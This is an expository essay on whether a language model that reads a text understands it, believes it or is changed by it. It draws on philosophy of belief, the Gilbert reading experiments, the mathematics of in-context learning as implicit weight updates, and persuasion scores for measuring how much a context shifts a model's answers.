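Suppose a pastry chef knows that bakers don't use frozen butter but has never wondered about vinegar. Her set is $\{\bar f v, \bar f\bar v\}$. If she applied the update to it, she would have no worlds left. Veltman calls this the absurd state, and he counts a sentence that leads to it as unacceptable to her. But she can also apply the rule to the novice's set and work out which two worlds the novice will have left after accepting the page. She might guess that the novice will soon put butter in the freezer. She knows precisely what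 change the sentence makes, and her own set stays the same.

So Veltman's definition allows for understanding without acceptance, and for acceptance without change. In his terms, a person already accepts a sentence if updating with it leaves their set unchanged, as when someone hears a fact they have known for years. Some sentences, such as "It might be raining", add nothing to anyone's knowledge of the world. A listener who accepts that sentence has only checked that rain is still possible as far as she knows. Order matters for such sentences. In Veltman's example, somebody knocks at the door and we hear "Maybe it's John" and then "It's Mary", which is fine. Adding "Maybe it's John" again would be odd, because "It's Mary" has ruled John out and the check now fails.

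Veltman's rules identify a conflict with what the chef knows, but they don't cover how she should revise her views if someone shows her a bakery full of frozen butter. The same kind of conflict arises when a model has learned 350°F from its training text and then receives a page recommending 450°F. Real conflicts are also usually a matter of degree. A page can make 450°F somewhat more likely without removing any worlds. Zeevat considers the absence of probabilities a flaw in update semantics as a description of human interpreters.

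### Whether comprehension brings belief with it

The chef works out how the sentence will affect someone else without accepting it herself. Descartes thought minds could do this because we first comprehend an idea and then decide whether to accept or reject it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested his view against Spinoza's in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*.

They compare the mind to a library. In Descartes's library, the librarian reads each new book and puts a red tag on it if it is fiction and a blue tag if it is not. A book without a tag is one that nobody has read. In Spinoza's library, only fiction gets a tag, which saves work, but a new novel looks just like nonfiction until the librarian tags it. Books end up classified the same way in both libraries if the librarian has time to finish, so one has to interrupt the tagging to tell the libraries apart.

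In the first experiment, 35 students saw 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", supposedly to learn words of the Hopi language. The words were nonsense, so nobody could judge the sentences from prior knowledge. After most sentences, "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students had to say which sentences had been true.

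| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences correctly identified | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences correctly identified | 55% | 35% |
| False sentences remembered as true | 21% | 33% |
| True sentences remembered as false | 22% | 17% |

Interruption made people worse at remembering which statements were false but did not affect their memory of which were true, as Spinoza's account of belief predicts. The share of false statements remembered as true rose from 21% to 33%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the drop in correct answers about false statements was significant.

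The second experiment tested whether people merely assume that what an experimenter shows them is true, and could drop the assumption if warned. Students watched a videotape of smiling men's faces and learned whether each man's happiness was real or faked. Interrupting them again reduced correct answers about the fake smiles, from 65% to 35%, but didn't reduce correct answers about the real ones. Telling students that a smile was fake before they saw it, rather than after, made no difference. A third experiment used facts about an imaginary animal, the glark. Students who had speed-read a false sentence about glarks, without being asked to judge it, were more likely to call it true a few moments later.

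A follow-up by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), tested whether falsehoods also affect decisions. People read crime reports with true statements in black and false ones in red (Marsh and Yang, 2017). In one report the false statements made the crime seem worse ("The robber had a gun"), and in another they made it seem milder. Some readers also had to watch for the digit 5 in strings of numbers. All the readers then recommended a prison sentence of up to 20 years. According to Read the Sequences' *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, the distracted readers recommended an average of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 5.83 when they made it seem milder. The other readers' averages were 7.03 and 6.03.

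### What later experiments did to Spinoza's case

If you learn that a twyrin is not a doctor, you have learned almost nothing, because a twyrin could still be anything else. The only way to store this is to remember the sentence and attach "false" to it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in a paper also called *Believe It or Not*, suspected that Gilbert's result depended on using statements like this. They showed 20 students faces with statements that are uninformative if false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", and statements that are informative if false, such as "this person owns a television". Interruption had the same effect on the first kind as in Gilbert's 1990 study. It did not affect how well students remembered that the second kind were false, presumably because they had already formed an impression of the person, such as someone who reads a lot.

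Their other experiment measured belief during reading, before memory could distort it. Sixteen students read a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then decided as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a word. When the statement was marked true, they recognised a related word such as "optimist" in 626 milliseconds on average. When it was marked false, they took 721. When they didn't yet know whether it was true, they took 698, although Spinoza's view predicts a time close to 626. The samples are small, but this is a more direct test of Spinoza's claim than asking people later what they remember.

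Plausibility also affects whether people accept a claim. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann, in *You don't have to believe*, note that most of the evidence for Gilbert's model came from fictitious facts, which readers have no knowledge to dispute. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. People mistook false claims for true more often than true claims for false when the claims were plausible, and the reverse when they were implausible.

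Guessing may explain much of the original asymmetry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people remember 60% of both "true" and "false" labels, and that when they have forgotten a label they guess "true" three times out of four. They will correctly identify 90% of the true sentences and 70% of the false ones. If an interruption halves the share of labels they remember to 30%, accuracy drops by 7.5 points for true sentences and 22.5 for false ones, even though memory for both has declined equally. Gilbert and colleagues considered this explanation and found that their students were, if anything, more inclined to answer "false" to sentences they had never seen, and didn't hesitate longer over interrupted sentences. But people may guess differently about a sentence they recognise than about one that is new to them.

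Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model that estimates the two kinds of guessing separately. They showed 208 people claims about invented brands, most with a badge marking the claim as true or false. One group saw mostly "true" badges and the other mostly "false" ones. If people mentally tag only falsehoods, they should remember "false" badges better, since they would have no way to tell a claim marked true from an unchecked one in memory. Among claims they recognised, people in the mostly "true" group remembered 62% of the "true" badges and 66% of the "false" ones, compared with 61% and 57% in the mostly "false" group. Neither difference was reliable. The guessing did shift, however, and *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* recounts that participants tended to guess whichever label they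 had come to expect.

Nadarevic and Bell didn't interrupt their participants, so their study tests the tagging system more than the effect of distraction. The evidence is also mixed. *Processing of veracity cues* found that people reading connected accounts of events more often mistook sentences marked false for true ones. Distracted readers seem prone to treat a plausible falsehood as true, at least if they have nothing to replace it with. This is much weaker than Spinoza's claim that nobody can comprehend a sentence without believing it, and the reaction times Hasson and colleagues recorded are evidence against that claim.

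### What it takes to believe something

Even if Spinoza were right about the first half-second of reading, one could ask whether what happens in it is belief. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks it is. According to *Biased by our imaginings*, he holds that anyone who reads "dogs are made of paper" believes this until they revise the belief a moment later. *Biased by our imaginings* objects that we call a state a belief to explain why it behaves as it does, and that we lose the explanation if we also use the word for states that behave quite differently.

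On dispositional accounts, a belief is nothing more than a disposition to that kind of behaviour in suitable circumstances. In Gilbert Ryle's example from 1949, a skater who believes that the ice is thin will say so if asked and will object if someone denies it. He will also skate warily, warn other people and imagine what would happen if he fell through. Reading that dogs are made of paper does not dispose anyone, even briefly, to keep a dog out of the rain, so on these accounts readers of that sentence do not come to believe it.

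Belief can therefore be partial. Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends a view of this type, describes a man who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work is closed. The man understands it and plans another route, but the next morning he finds himself driving towards the bridge. He has some of the dispositions of a person who believes the bridge is closed and lacks others, and Schwitzgebel sees no need for a further fact about whether he really believes it.

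A common objection is that belief must be more than dispositions, because a good enough spy has all the outward ones without believing. A defender can answer that the spy's private thoughts differ from a believer's, and Schwitzgebel does count dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. That answer is harder to apply to a language model, because it isn't clear what would count as a private thought. Other philosophers, such as Jerry Fodor, hold that a belief is a stored representation that produces the dispositions. For them, a model that gave 450°F in every task one could think of would provide strong evidence of belief, but they would still want to know what inside it produced the answers. Both camps would agree that a single recipe is poor evidence of belief.

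### Understanding as application

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that applying a text to one's own situation is part of understanding it, not a later step. His model is a judge who adapts an old law to a present case. As The Christian Humanist's *Blogging Through Truth and Method* (2013) explains, the judge's task is practical, but the judgment isn't an arbitrary revision, because the judge also has to be faithful to the law. The law becomes concrete only when it is applied. Gadamer thought the same was true for a preacher with a biblical text, and for readers in general.

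If Gadamer is right, the chef who seems to understand the baking page perfectly but ignores it might not have understood it. The Italian jurist Emilio Betti objected that Gadamer's view allowed arbitrary interpretations. A reader who applies a text to his own concerns risks reading them into it, and then can't find out what it meant independently of him. The American critic E. D. Hirsch separated a text's meaning, which stays fixed, from its significance, which varies with the reader. For example, a historian can explain a repealed tax on windows even though it no longer applies to anyone.

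That example seems to defeat the strong version of Gadamer's claim, but not a weaker one. Understanding a text may well require being *able* to apply it to cases it doesn't mention. A historian who couldn't say which houses would have owed the tax wouldn't have understood it. Someone who could recite "preheat the oven to 450°F" but didn't know what to do with an oven marked in Celsius would have a poor grasp of the instruction. The chef can apply the instruction to other ovens without ever turning up her own.

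### Being guided by a text

A recipe with 450°F in it might match the page by accident. Wittgenstein examined a deliberately simple version of the difference between matching a text and being guided by it in *Philosophical Investigations* (sections 156 to 178). He used "reading" to mean only saying aloud what is on the page, whether or not the reader understands it. A beginner who says the right word may have read it, guessed it or remembered it, and would sound the same in each case.

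The sensation of reading doesn't reliably distinguish a reader from a guesser. Wittgenstein imagined a man who reads an unfamiliar text fluently but, because of a drug, feels as though he is reciting something he has learned by heart. We would still say that he is reading. Wittgenstein also imagined a drugged man who looks at marks that belong to no alphabet and speaks words as they come to him, with every sensation of reading. We might well hesitate to say that this man is reading.

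If reading means deriving sounds from letters by a rule, we need to know what counts as deriving. A pupil who copies a printed text into handwriting, using a table that pairs the two kinds of letters, is deriving one from the other. If he always writes the letter after the one in the table, he is still following a rule. But if he can change the rule after every letter, in any way he likes, no line separates deriving from writing at random. Wittgenstein compared the search for the essence of deriving to stripping an artichoke of its leaves to find the real artichoke.

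Being guided also varies from case to case. One person can lead another, who is blindfolded, by the hand across a field. A dancer follows a partner, and a walker follows a path while thinking of something else. These cases share no single experience. If you pay attention while copying a doodle, you will probably notice nothing special, though afterwards you may insist that the doodle was guiding your hand. Wittgenstein also asked how anyone could *feel* that the letters cause the words, given that we find out about causes by experiment.

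He didn't describe such an experiment, and he resisted any single definition. In ordinary cases, we settle the question by the circumstances, such as whether the pupil learned the alphabet, whether he gets the next page right, and what he does when a word is unfamiliar. Several of these concern what would have happened with a different text. If the page had given 425°F, a recipe guided by it should have changed, while one that matched by luck should not have. A model's report that the page influenced it, however sincere it sounds, can't replace changing the page and checking the recipe.

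Wittgenstein allowed that a person could serve as a reading machine, so being guided by a text, in his sense, requires much less than understanding it. The program that copies the nearest number before "°F" is also guided by the text in this sense.

### Triggering a response and setting one up

A text that sets off a response is also different from one that changes which response something else will set off. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, called these triggering and structuring causes. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of, say, turning down the volume. With a thermostat, a drop in temperature triggers the heating, and it has that effect because someone wired the thermostat that way.

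Dretske wanted to show how what a state represents could matter to behaviour when nerve signals seem enough to explain it. A jay that has once been sick after eating a monarch butterfly will refuse the next one. The sight of the second butterfly triggers the refusal. According to Dretske, the earlier experience rewired the bird so that a state indicating monarchs now produces refusal, and this rewiring happened because of what the state indicates. Critics have replied that the real structuring causes are particular past events, such as one unpleasant meal, and that the state's meaning plays no part in the explanation. The distinction between triggering and structuring causes doesn't depend on who is right.

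Suppose a user gives a model the baking page and, ten messages later, asks for a cake recipe. The request triggers the recipe. The page is a structuring cause, because it is part of why this request now produces a recipe that calls for 450°F. The page's effect ends with the conversation, just as opening a drawing program makes mouse movements draw lines only until someone closes the program. Fine-tuning on documents that presuppose the claim is more like rewiring the computer. Because restructuring can be temporary, showing that a text altered how a model responds to later requests doesn't establish lasting change.

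### What a fair test would have to look for

Testing whether a page influenced a model's recipe requires comparing runs that differ only in the text. Removing the page also shortens the input, so replacing it with another page of the same length gives a better comparison. The same request can produce different recipes by chance, so the test also has to compare many recipes, or the probabilities the model assigns to them.

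To show uptake, the output has to follow the page's meaning when the wording changes. Writing "four hundred and fifty degrees" should barely change the answers, while adding "never" before "preheat the oven to 450°F" should change them a great deal. Both edits would catch the copying program. The questions should also cover cases the page doesn't mention, and the page's claims should be invented. The test should include questions like the one the chef answered about the novice, such as what someone who trusted the page would expect to happen to the cake. A model that understands the page but rejects it can then pass by answering these well, even if it bakes at 350°F.

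A test of acceptance needs many different tasks in which the claim stays in the background, like writing the smart-oven code, because one disposition is only a small part of a belief. It should use claims that the model didn't already hold, so that the page has something to change. The test can also use Gilbert's method of labelling, by adding a note that the page is a hoax. If the model gives 450°F just as often with the note as without it, it either isn't treating the note as a reason to reject the claim or isn't using the note at all, and a separate question about the note can help to tell which. Some models may also tend to agree with whatever they are asked about, so the test needs comparable false claims that the page never made, much as Gilbert and colleagues included sentences their students had never seen.

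A test of lasting change has to compare the model, in a new conversation, with a copy that never received the page. A difference between them would show that the page had a lasting effect, but the model might only have become more likely to produce the string "450°F", just as a person can recite an advertisement without believing it. To find out whether the model retained the claim and still treated it as true, researchers would have to repeat the tests of uptake and acceptance in the new conversation.

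## The mathematics of a temporary change

A model with the baking page in its context has exactly the same weights as a copy without it, yet the two may write different recipes. In principle, altering the copy's weights could have the same effect as giving it the page. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a suitable alteration almost always exists, and gave a formula for it.

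The result is roughly like putting a 400-gram bowl on a kitchen scale. The scale then shows the same readings as an empty one whose dial someone has turned forward by 400 grams, even though the bowl hasn't turned the dial. Text in a model's context is like the bowl, except that the equivalent turn of the dial depends on what one weighs next.

### Moving the text into the weights

The proof starts with one transformer block, an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. Suppose the block is processing the last token of "Preheat the oven to". Call that token's vector $x$ and the baking page $C$. Let $A(C,x)$ be the attention layer's output at that token with the page in the context, and $A(x)$ its output without the page. The context vector is the difference between them:

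$$\delta = A(C,x) - A(x)$$

Attention is the only part of the block that takes information from other tokens, so $\delta$ contains everything the page contributes through this block at this position.

The feed-forward network first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, $W$. With the page present, this gives $W A(C,x)$. To get the same result without the page, we need a change $\Delta W$ that satisfies

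$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C,x)$$

Subtracting $W A(x)$ from both sides leaves $\Delta W A(x) = W\delta$. So the change has to turn the no-page output into $W\delta$, and this matrix does it:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

The $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row, and $\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$ is the squared length of $A(x)$, the sum of its squared entries. If we multiply $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$, the row times the column gives the squared length, which cancels the denominator and leaves $W\delta$. The rest of the network then receives the same numbers as before and produces the same output. The formula is exact whenever $A(x)$ isn't zero.

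A small example uses vectors with two entries:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(x)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(C,x)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The context vector is $(0,2)$. Multiplying it by $W$ gives $(0,2)$ again, and the squared length of $A(x)$ is 1, so

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

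With the page and the original weights, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

Without the page but with the altered weights, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

$\Delta W$ has rank one, because every row is a multiple of the same row. Many other matrices would have the same effect on $A(x)$, but Dherin and colleagues show that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It also has no effect on any vector at right angles to $A(x)$. If we think of the feed-forward network as a memory, in which each unit responds to a pattern and then adds a vector, the update changes the patterns but not the added vectors.

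### From one block to a working model

In a real transformer, the attention layer's output also goes into the residual stream, bypassing the feed-forward network. Changing $W$ can't reproduce that part of the page's effect, so Dherin and colleagues also add $\delta$ to the bias, a constant vector at the end of that network. For a model with many blocks, they start with the first and work upwards. Once the altered first block gives the right output, the second block receives the right input, and the same argument applies to it.

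The researchers checked the formula on a small transformer that they had trained to work out linear rules from examples. Each prompt contained 100 examples of a rule and one new case to predict. On 100 new rules, the answers from the model with the prompt and the model with altered weights agreed to within about one ten-millionth. Since the proof guarantees that the answers are equal, this mainly shows that the formula was implemented correctly. The proof doesn't depend on how attention works, so it also holds for any other layer that can combine a token with a context, including those in the recurrent networks that were common before transformers.

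The original version covered only the last token and the first block, and its treatment of the bypass didn't quite match the standard design. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended it to every token position, every block and the rescaling steps between layers. In a five-layer transformer trained on similar linear rules, the predicted outputs, computed with a separate update for each token position, closely matched the real ones at every block.

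Many current models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, have no bias to absorb the second change. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) found other weights that can absorb it. In one test, they asked Gemma 3 for a Mars weather forecast from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. For each new token, they computed a fresh set of altered weights to replace both the prompt and everything the model had written so far. The altered model picked the same token as the original every time with 32-bit numbers. With less precise 16-bit numbers, it agreed 87.5% of the time, or 100% with a more stable version of the formula. The method also worked on another model, Falcon 7B, and on a prompt that included an image.

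Goldwaser and colleagues calculated the altered weights from the output of every block, which they first had to record by running the original model on the full prompt. So the method can't avoid processing the text.

### Whether a prompt trains the model

If a prompt acts like a change to the weights, that change may resemble the ones made by training, which uses gradient descent. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. They then calculate how the loss would change with each weight, and move all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. After OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 could learn tasks from examples in its prompt, several groups suggested that transformers do something similar to gradient descent while processing the examples.

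In one simple case, they can. Suppose a prompt lists two purchases, 1 kilo of flour for €2 and 2 kilos for €4, and asks for the price of 3 kilos. A gradient-descent learner might predict the price as $w$ times the number of kilos, starting from $w = 0$. If the loss is half the average squared error, its slope at the start is

$$-\frac{1\times 2 + 2\times 4}{2} = -5$$

With a step size of 0.4, $w$ moves to 2, and the predicted price of 3 kilos is €6. (A smaller step would have needed repeating.)

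Now take an attention head without the exponential and the division that normally turn scores into weights. Let the kilos be the keys, the prices the values and the 3 the query. The scores are $3\times1=3$ and $3\times2=6$. The weighted sum of the prices is $3\times2+6\times4=30$, and scaling it by 0.2 gives €6 again. The two methods agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order. For $N$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, and a step size of $\eta$,

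$$\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^{T}\Big)\,x \;=\; \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^{T}x)$$

The bracket on the left contains the learner's weights after one step from zero. The simplified attention head computes the right side without ever forming those weights.

Akyürek and colleagues published a construction of this kind in 2022, and von Oswald and colleagues published a simpler one in 2023, with weights set by hand. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea to ordinary attention and to classification tasks. Such a learner's final weights don't depend on the query, whereas $\Delta W$ does, so its gradient step is not in general the same change as $\Delta W$.

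A transformer that can run gradient descent doesn't necessarily do so. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald's construction would need query and key matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries were zero. LLaMA's real matrices are far less sparse. The construction's weights also depend on the number of examples in the prompt, and it isn't clear how a model's weights could be set to match that number before the prompt arrives. Finally, gradient descent on a batch of examples averages over them, so their order makes no difference, whereas shuffling the examples in a prompt can change a model's answers considerably. This last objection is weaker against versions of gradient descent that take the examples one at a time.

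The main evidence from realistic models came from Dai and colleagues in 2023. They compared how a GPT-style model's activations changed when it received examples in a prompt and when it was fine-tuned on them, and concluded that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison and found that one of the similarity measures could give a score of 0.25 to two changes made of random noise. It corrected the measures and added an untrained model as a control, since such a model can't learn from examples in its prompt. On one set of film reviews, the similarity score for attention outputs was 0.05 in the trained model and 0.09 in the untrained one. The trained model scored higher on some other comparisons, but not consistently.

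Deutch and colleagues also noted that when a model processes a prompt, the result at layer 5 depends only on the layers below it. In gradient descent, the change to layer 5 also depends on the layers above, because the loss is computed from the model's final output. They tried a variant of gradient descent that updates each layer using only that layer's own prediction. Average similarity rose but remained low, going from 0.10 to 0.17 on one corrected measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the other.

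The dispute bears on whether models accept what they read. Gradient descent treats the answers in its examples as correct, since it moves the weights towards reproducing them. If models ran it on their prompts, something like Spinoza's view would be true of them, at least for prompts made of questions and answers. Dherin and colleagues recount some evidence on this. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the answers in a prompt's examples with random ones did surprisingly little harm, which suggests that the examples mostly helped the models recall a task they had already learned. Later work by Wei and colleagues found that larger models start to follow examples whose answers have been switched. So larger models make more use of the answers, but they may not do so by gradient descent.

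Dherin and colleagues also describe a version of gradient descent that applies to any prompt. They add the text to the context one token at a time and compute the altered weights after each token, which gives a sequence $W_0, W_1, W_2$ and so on. They then write each step as

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla L_i(W_i), \qquad L_i(W) = \operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^{T} W)$$

Here $h$ is $1/\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$, $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient of the loss, and $\Delta_i$ equals $(W_i - W_{i+1})/h$. The trace multiplies the matching entries of $\Delta_i$ and $W$ and adds the products, so the gradient is $\Delta_i$. Substituting this gradient into the first equation gives $W_{i+1}$.

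This has the form of training, but the loss at each step is defined by the step itself, whereas in real training the developers choose the loss first and the steps follow from it. One could write any sequence of matrices as gradient descent by defining a loss to fit each step, so the general gradient-descent form is partly a consequence of algebra.

Dherin and colleagues' comparison with fine-tuning is better evidence. They fine-tuned a small transformer, already trained on linear rules, on examples of a new rule, one at a time and in the same order as in the prompt. Errors fell similarly whether the model was fine-tuned on the examples or given them in the prompt, and the changes to the weights pointed in similar directions. But the model had only one layer and was trained for exactly this kind of task, so the result may not extend to a language model reading a page of baking advice, which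 isn't a list of inputs and correct outputs.

### Whether the page has changed the model

Goldwaser and colleagues mention an emerging view that a model "doesn't just process the context; it absorbs it." The mathematics gives this view some support, because the two routes match exactly and the alterations resemble ones that researchers make on purpose. Meng and colleagues, for example, edited facts stored in a model by making rank-one changes to its feed-forward weights, so a change of this form can carry a fact such as the oven temperature for a cake.

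However, the computer multiplies by the original $W$ the whole time it processes the page, and $\Delta W$ appears only if a researcher works it out afterwards. Goldwaser and colleagues similarly point out that being able to rewrite a context as a change of weights doesn't show that the transformer runs this learning procedure. They also note that infinitely many different changes would give the same output, so there is no single answer to which weights the page "changed". In theory, the whole change could even be put into the last layer, although rounding errors make that unreliable in practice.

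The update also differs from one query token to the next. In the earlier example, the altered matrix gave the right result for a token whose no-page output was $(1,0)$. Suppose another token's output is $(1,1)$ with or without the page. The original weights turn this into $(2,1)$, which is correct, but the altered weights turn it into $(2,3)$. One matrix could suit both tokens, but with more tokens than entries in the vector, an exact fit for all of them would usually be impossible. This description therefore gives the model different weights for every token it processes, unlike a person who changes her mind about oven temperatures and can bring the same new belief to every question. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, average the updates into a single permanent one, which only approximates the effect of the text.

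Without that extra step, the change lasts only while the page is in the context. If the page isn't there, $A(C,x)$ and $A(x)$ are the same, so $\delta$ and $\Delta W$ are both zero. The result describes a temporary influence that Dretske would call a structuring cause, because the page alters what the model does with the next token.

Most importantly for the question of understanding, the proof requires only that the model can process the text. The same formula gives a $\Delta W$ for the baking page with all its words shuffled. It also works if the model's weights are random numbers, as in a network before any training. A large $\Delta W$ would mean that the text had a large effect on that layer's computation, but a string of random letters might have a large effect too.

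None of this is evidence against understanding, since nonsense also causes activity in the brains of readers who can understand sentences. To learn anything about uptake from $\Delta W$, we have to compare the updates for different texts, such as reworded and negated versions of the baking page. The theorem guarantees an update for each version, but whether the updates follow the meaning depends on what the model learned in training.

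## Comparing answers with and without the text

One can test whether a text influences a model by asking the model a question with and without the text in front of it, then comparing the answers. This needs no access to the model's weights. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Austria's official language. A model normally answers "German". The added text might report a census showing that most Austrians speak Tagalog, a language of the Philippines.

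A text may shift a model's probabilities a lot without changing its most likely answer, so comparing two single answers can miss the shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives German a probability of 0.9 and Tagalog 0.1 without the census report, and 0.2 and 0.8 with it. In this example the most likely answer changes too. Researchers have proposed several ways to express such a shift in probabilities as a single number.

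### Putting a number on the shift

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define the persuasion score of a context $c$ for a question $q$ as

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\, \ln \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $a$. This is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is zero when the two sets are the same. For the Austrian example, if we take $p(a \mid q)$ to be the model's answer with no text, it comes to

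$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx -0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36$$

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the score in this before-and-after way, but Du and colleagues define $p(a \mid q)$ differently, as the average of the model's answers over many possible contexts. They then define the susceptibility score of a question as the average persuasion score of those contexts:

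$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\, \psi(c, q)$$

This equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is the average drop in our uncertainty about the answer when we learn which text the model received.

The score depends on which answer is used as the reference. Suppose the only two contexts are the census report and a sentence about football that leaves German at 0.9, and that they are equally likely. The average answer is then 0.55 German and 0.45 Tagalog. Measured against this average, the census report scores only 0.26 nats. The football sentence scores 0.29, even though the model would have given the same answer without it. The susceptibility score is about 0.28. So a positive persuasion score, as Du and colleagues define it, doesn't by itself show that a text changed the model's answer to the bare question. This probably mattered less in their experiments, because only six of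 the 600 contexts for each kind of question mentioned the person or place being asked about, so the average mostly reflects how the model answers after a sentence about something else.

The persuasion score also has no direction. A text that moved the model from German to Hungarian could score as high as the census report. Nguyen and colleagues' targeted persuasion score measures movement towards a chosen answer. It uses the Wasserstein distance $W$, which treats probability like sand and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into another. If $\sigma$ is the target, the score is

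$$\rho = W(p_{\text{without}}, \sigma) - W(p_{\text{with}}, \sigma)$$

In the basic version, the target has all of its probability on one answer, and the model's distance from the target is the amount of probability that would have to move to that answer, counting all other answers equally. With Tagalog as the target, the model starts 0.9 away and ends 0.2 away, so the score is 0.7. A score of 1 would mean that the text had moved all of the model's probability from other answers to the target, and −1 would mean the reverse.

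Other versions of the score give credit for moving closer to the target. Suppose a model rates a film on a scale from 0 to 9, putting all its probability on 4 before a favorable review and all of it on 7 afterward. If the target is 9, the basic score is zero because the model gave 9 no probability either time. A version based on the distance between ratings gives 0.33, because the distance to the target falls from 5/9 to 2/9.

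Du's and Nguyen's groups looked only at the model's probabilities for the next token. This works for an answer like "German" but not for an essay or a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. With such a model, one would have to collect many complete answers with and without the text and count how often each answer occurs.

### Influence that the top answer hides

Earlier studies often measured how often a model kept its original answer when a text contradicted it. Liu, Du and colleagues point out in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) that a context could cut the probability of an answer from 95% to 51% without this method recording any effect. If all the lost probability went to one rival answer, the shift would be 0.8 nats, and the basic targeted score towards the rival would be 0.44.

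Nguyen and colleagues found this kind of influence in Qwen-2.5, a family of small open models. They asked the models to rate films after ten reviews, nine favourable and one hostile, and tried the hostile review in each position. In all four sizes of model, the hostile review shifted the probabilities toward lower ratings more when it came first or last than when it was in the middle. The most probable ratings showed no such pattern.

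A small average change can also hide large changes in individual answers. In another test, a model placed sentences from British party manifestos on a five-point scale from left to right, with or without experts' definitions of the terms. For sentences on social issues, adding the definitions moved its answers towards the experts' ratings by an average of only 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the standard deviation was about 0.3, so the definitions must have moved some answers much closer to the experts' ratings and others much further away.

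Du and colleagues tested whether a text has less influence on a model's answers when the model already knows a lot about the subject. They used 122 kinds of question, such as what the capital of a place is, with 50 real and 50 invented names for each. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real names were significantly less susceptible to the text for 73 kinds of open question and 61 kinds of yes-or-no question. Liu and colleagues found no difference between well-known and obscure names, and larger models were no less susceptible than small ones. However, they used a faster method that estimates susceptibility from how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input vectors, without trying any contexts. On one Llama model, its correlation with the original method was 0.76 for open questions and 0.47 for yes-or-no questions, so the change of method may explain some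 of the disagreement.

### Whether the meaning does the moving

A high persuasion score shows only that a text had a large effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that correctly names the Beatles as the performers of "Here Comes the Sun" might answer incorrectly after the sentence "Falafel wraps make ostriches burp." If so, the sentence would get a high persuasion score for that question, even though it gives no reason to change the answer.

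We can test whether the meaning of the census report causes the shift towards Tagalog by changing the text or the question and comparing the answers.

| Change | Expected if meaning is responsible | What this result would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the report | About the same shift towards Tagalog | The model responds only to the exact wording |
| Negate it ("Tagalog is not the official language of Austria") | No shift towards Tagalog | Any mention of Tagalog near Austria is enough |
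| Shuffle its words | A much smaller shift | The words have the same effect in any order |
| Replace it with irrelevant text of equal length | Almost no shift | Any text would do |
| Ask something that needs an inference ("Would a court in Vienna publish its rulings in a Germanic language?") | More answers of "no" | The model can only repeat the word "Tagalog" |

Suppose the original report raises the probability of Tagalog by 0.70, irrelevant text by 0.02, the shuffled report by 0.45 and the negated one by 0.30. The report clearly influences the model, and its subject matters. But much of the effect seems to come from certain words, since the probability of Tagalog rises even when the text denies the claim. The persuasion score for the original report would be 1.36 nats regardless of the results for the other versions.

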